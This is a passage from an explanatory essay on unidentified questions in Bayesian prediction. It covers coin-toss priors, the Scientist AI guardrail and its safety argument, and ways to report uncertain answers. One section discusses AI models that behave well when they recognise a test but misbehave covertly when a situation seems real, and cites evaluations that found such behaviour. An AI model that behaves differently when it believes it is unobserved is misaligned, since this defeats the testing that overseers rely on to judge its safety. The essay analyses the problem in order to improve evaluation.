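1. Replace the prior with others that a reasonable person might hold. If the answer moves by less than some tolerance, say 0.05, accept it. Both coins with a thousand tosses pass.
2. For each remaining coin, simulate much more data of the kind already collected, and replace the prior again. For the coin with two tosses, 200 tosses reduce the gap from 0.25 to about 0.01, so more tosses would settle the question. For the untossed coins, further tosses of the other coin leave the gaps at 0.30 and 0.75.
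3. For the coins whose gap stays open, calculate the mutual-information term. At 0.19 nats, the predictor's own uncertainty measure already warns the user. At 0.005 it does not, so nobody should see the 0.95 without a warning.

The order of the tests matters. An analyst who began with the mutual-information term and a cut-off of 0.01 would accept the 0.95 without running the other tests. One who began with simulated data would group the coin tossed twice with the coins tossed a thousand times, because more tosses would settle the answer for all three.

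The sequence also handles two cases where single tests did not work. The coin with the Beta(500, 500) prior correctly passes the first step. The sensor fault fails that step, and more readings of the total error never remove the gap.

Its main weakness is that the result depends on which alternative priors the analyst tries. With only Beta(90, 10) and Beta(45, 5), the 0.95 moves to 0.90 at most, which is right at the tolerance. As a backup, the analyst can send any coin with zero shrinkage to the second step whatever the alternatives show, because checking shrinkage doesn't require anyone to have thought of Beta(2, 8).

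### What remains possible for a large network

For a finished language model, the closest equivalent of the first step is the test with stated base rates and control questions. Testing one question and two controls, each with two base rates and five wordings, takes 30 queries. Asking models from other developers takes about as little work, but they share many errors, so only their disagreement is very informative.

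The second step takes a lot of computation if done literally. An analyst would have to train networks with different starting assumptions on datasets of different sizes, which means at least four full training runs. But whether a question is unidentified depends on the question and the data, not on the network, so someone who understands the subject can write down the rival hypotheses and work out whether they predict different data. This takes an expert's time but no training runs, although it will miss any hypothesis the expert does not think of.

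The third step has no good substitute. Measuring disagreement between seeds requires several training runs, and the resulting models can agree on the very questions where a warning is needed. Retraining without the relevant documents requires a new run for every question. In practice, a user of a large model can change a stated base rate and reason about rival hypotheses, and should treat a confident answer that fails either check as unsupported.

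### Does a model behave well when it believes nobody is watching?

Before release, developers test AI models by putting them in situations where they could do harm and recording how the models behave. If a model behaves well in every test, one hypothesis is that it is *consistent* and behaves well everywhere. Another is that it is *test-dependent*, behaving well when it recognises a test but sometimes misbehaving when it thinks the situation is real.

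Let d be the probability that the model recognises a test, and m the probability that a test-dependent model misbehaves in a situation it takes to be real. A test-dependent model then passes a test with probability 1 − (1 − d)m, while a consistent one always passes. After n clean tests, Bayes' rule gives

odds of test-dependent to consistent = prior odds × [1 − (1 − d)m]ⁿ

If the model recognises every test, d and the bracket both equal 1, so a million clean tests would not change someone's initial probability that the model is test-dependent, whether it was 5% or 50%. This has the same structure as Young's two-region construction, with tests as the region that supplies all the data.

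If the model sometimes fails to recognise a test, enough tests can in principle answer the question, though each may provide very little evidence. The table shows how many clean tests would cut the odds by a factor of 20.

| Chance of recognising a test, d | Chance of misbehaving when it seems real, m | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | No number is enough |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | About 3,000 |
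| 0.5 | 0.1 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | About 60,000 |

Making the tests more realistic can therefore help far more than adding tests. But a model that acts differently only when a rare opportunity arises would pass almost any practical number of tests.

This problem occurs in practice. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models put the probability of being in an evaluation at 15 to 55% even when the prompt described real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2.

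A high rate of recognition does not show that a model is test-dependent, because a model that behaves consistently may recognise tests too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found across 37 open models that detecting a test and behaving differently in it can diverge substantially, so measuring d in the formula does not reveal m. Bad results are also ambiguous. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave in a test because it has detected that its actions are simulated and have no consequences. Such a model might still behave well in real use.

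An observation for which the hypotheses predict different results could settle the matter. One candidate is to change the model's belief about being tested while keeping the task the same. This should change the behaviour of a test-dependent model but not of a consistent one. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness decreased it. This is evidence that those models are test-dependent, but it isn't conclusive because the intervention may have changed other beliefs too.

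Comparing tests with real use is another candidate. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses tasks from real deployment to find out whether the model's suspicion comes from the task or from the artificial environment. If the task causes the suspicion and the same tasks occur in real use, the model should be equally suspicious there, and its behaviour in the test remains a reasonable guide. If the environment causes it, the model's behaviour in the test is a much weaker guide to real use.

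### The Scientist AI and its safety argument

The Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing, is designed to answer questions like this one. It is meant to predict without having goals. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe three uses: helping human scientists, helping researchers build smarter AI safely, and acting as a *guardrail* that checks the actions of other AI systems and blocks those too likely to cause harm.

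The predictor estimates the posterior probability of statements written in ordinary language. Before training, a processing step separates established facts from claims, so that "X is true" and "someone wrote X" become different statements. This is meant to make the predictor explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers.

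In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that training such a system is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They group all possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction within a group. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

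The proof only has to average over the groups. The main argument is about why R and C should be small. Serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, which are rare among all possible errors, and nothing in the training process selects for them.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Gradually harming 100 users might require the guardrail to miss the danger in 100 conversational turns per user, or 10,000 errors in total. If each error occurred independently in 1% of predictors, the probability of all of them occurring together would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

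A bad prior, however, can produce coordinated errors without any hidden goal. Suppose the prior makes slow manipulation look harmless and the data contain little evidence about it. The exact posterior will then underestimate the risk on all 10,000 turns. The theorem measures harm by the posterior itself, so it does not count this predictor as dangerous. The paper states that safety is relative to the posterior and that the theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the hazards. The theorems also do not cover a prior or a dataset that someone has engineered to steer the outcome. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover isolated honest mistakes.

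More computing power does not help with this, because it only brings the predictor closer to the posterior, whatever prior that posterior contains. Reporting intervals does not solve the problem either. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) suggests asking whether the posterior probability of an event lies between, say, 0.90 and 0.95. Given the data and the prior, that statement is either true or false, so any remaining doubt about it reflects limited computation. With enough computation, the interval for the untossed coin with a Beta(95, 5) prior would shrink to exactly 0.95, which a user could easily mistake for a sign of strong evidence.

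The choice of prior is a partial safeguard. The 2026 paper calls for a broad, neutral prior, such as one that favours theories with short descriptions. If a theory takes L bits to state, its prior probability is proportional to 2^(−L). But L depends on the language used to state the theory. Suppose that "test-dependent" takes ten more bits to describe than "consistent" in one language, and only two more in another. If these are the only two hypotheses, the prior probability that the model is test-dependent is 0.1% in the first language and 20% in the second, and tests that the model recognises will never bring these two probabilities closer together. The 2025 proposal does not specify which language to use.

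Moral claims are a harder case. The processing step turns "torture is wrong" into a record that someone said so, which is true or false regardless of one's views on ethics. Bengio and colleagues state that the system is not guaranteed to converge to the moral truth, even if moral claims have truth values. If two moral theories predict the same record of what people say and do, their relative odds remain the same as in the prior. Any probability such a system gave to a moral claim would therefore need a flag by default.

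### Acting on the worst plausible theory

A guardrail that averages over theories can approve an action that is very dangerous under one plausible theory. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

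Suppose there are four theories.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1% | 100% |
| B | 0.30 | 2% | 33% |
| C | 0.08 | 5% | 8% |
| D | 0.02 | 60% | 2% |

The average probability of harm is 2.8%. With α at 5%, the rule drops theory D and uses a harm probability of 5%. With α at 1%, it keeps D and uses 60%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 10% would allow the action if it used the average or the rule with α at 5%, but would block it with α at 1%.

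Under this rule, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays on the list and the true probability of harm never exceeds the one the guardrail uses. This holds because, when the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability does not rise on average, so the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

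The rule is well suited to unidentified questions. For example, the test-dependent hypothesis would stay on the list after any number of tests that the model recognises, if α is small enough. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related pair of theories, one predicting whether harm occurs and the other whether someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can separate the two, and the rule can keep both on the list.

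But the guarantee requires the true theory to have some prior probability, and the smaller that probability is, the smaller α must be. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 1% if the true theory's prior probability is 20%, and below 0.005% if it is 0.1%. If the prior probability is zero, no α works. An overconfident prior can come close to zero for some theories. For example, Beta(95, 5) gives all the biases below one half a combined probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, so any workable version of the rule would ignore them.

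In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an earlier essay on the same idea, Bengio calls missing hypotheses the really serious danger. Considering a wrong hypothesis only makes the system too cautious, but missing a hypothesis can make it confidently wrong. Drawing more samples from the system does not reveal the gap, because it almost never samples a hypothesis it considers negligible. As a safeguard, Bengio proposes having the system consider every theory in the human literature that fits the data. This would help with known rivals such as test dependence, but not with hypotheses that people have also missed.

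### Four ways to report a flagged answer

The table gives four possible reports for the untossed coin with a Beta(95, 5) prior and for a model whose good behaviour may depend on recognising tests. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of causing harm on some task if it is consistent and a 10% chance if it is test-dependent, and that reasonable people put the probability of test dependence between 5% and 50%.

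| Report | Untossed coin | Model that passed its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Range over priors | 0.20 to 0.95 | 0.6% to 5.1% chance of harm |
| Answer under a named assumption | 0.95 if the coin comes from the mint that the prior describes | 0.1% if the model acts the same when it does not suspect a test |
| Abstention | No answer | No answer, and the guardrail blocks the task |
| Observation that would settle it | Tosses of this coin | The same tests with the model's suspicion removed |

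**A range over priors** shows how much the answer depends on the starting assumptions. The usual objection is that a wide range leaves people unable to act. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues saw something like this in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and any reward above a limit caused an explosion that ended the episode. With α close to zero, the list of theories was long and the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, the agent often died. At intermediate values, the cautious rule performed much like the simple average. The game does not test unidentified questions, though, because theories that predict the same rewards also predict the same explosions.

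A wide range is harmless if every value in it leads to the same decision. With a 10% limit on the chance of harm, the guardrail can allow the task whether the estimate is 0.6% or 5.1%. If the limit is 1%, those two estimates lead to different decisions, and a single averaged figure would hide that the decision depends on the prior. Paralysis is a problem only in this second case, where there is good reason to hesitate.

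**An answer under a named assumption** keeps the useful part of the prediction and shows what it rests on. It also lets people use their own priors. If q is the probability that the model is test-dependent, the chance of harm is

0.1% × (1 − q) + 10% × q

This stays below 1% as long as q is below about 9%. People who disagree about q may still agree on whether it is below 9%.

One objection is that this leaves the hard part to a user who may know less than the predictor, although the 9% figure reduces the user's task to one comparison. A more worrying objection is that the assumption a language model names may not be the one that produced its answer. The Scientist AI's Explainer component proposes unobserved statements relevant to a question, and the predictor assigns them probabilities. Those statements are a natural place to look for the assumption, but Bengio and colleagues accept that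 some of what a network represents may never appear in words. A user can check the named assumption by asking the system to suppose the opposite. If the answer barely changes, the system has probably named the wrong assumption.

**Abstention** is the simplest report, and the Scientist AI's design already allows for it, because the predictor always gives a probability but the surrounding program can withhold it. However, abstention can hide useful priors. If the untossed coin really does come from the magician's shop, abstaining withholds an excellent guess of 0.95. It also doesn't show why the answer was withheld. Bengio's 2025 talk describes sorting answers into true, false and unknown according to whether the probability is close to 1, close to 0 or neither. Under that scheme, a coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would get the same "unknown" as an untossed coin with a flat prior, while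 the unsupported 0.95 might count as "true".

The best reply is that a system can show a number, labelled as a starting assumption, but refuse to act on it. This makes sense where doing nothing is the safe option, but often it isn't. For example, a patient may die while a doctor waits for a better estimate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail needs a separate analysis wherever abstaining is itself risky.

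**The observation that would settle the matter** is the only one of the four reported items that shows people how to resolve the problem. For an unidentified question, the predictor has to name a new kind of data, because people told only to get "more data" would repeat the same tests. It should also say roughly how much data to collect, because an overconfident prior takes a lot of data to correct. Suppose the untossed coin is fair. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, a flat prior and Beta(2, 8) give 0.50 and 0.47, which is probably close enough. Beta(95, 5) still gives 0.73, and it takes about a thousand tosses to bring it within 0.05 of the answer under Beta(2, 8).

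The report is useful even when the deciding observation is impossible, too slow or dangerous. For example, nobody should give a powerful model real, unmonitored opportunities to do harm just to learn whether it would take them. The people in charge can still learn from the report that their decision rests on a prior and that more tests of the kind already run will not change that. The report may also help them find a safer substitute, such as changing what the model believes about being watched while people continue to watch it.

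These reports work better together. For the model that passed its tests, a useful answer would give the range of 0.6% to 5.1% and state that it depends on whether the model behaves differently when it does not suspect a test. It would also give 9% as the point where a 1% limit would block the task, and name the intervention that could narrow the range. If nobody can run that intervention before the decision and the range still crosses the limit, abstaining is reasonable for an optional task, but for an urgent one someone has to choose a prior and defend it.
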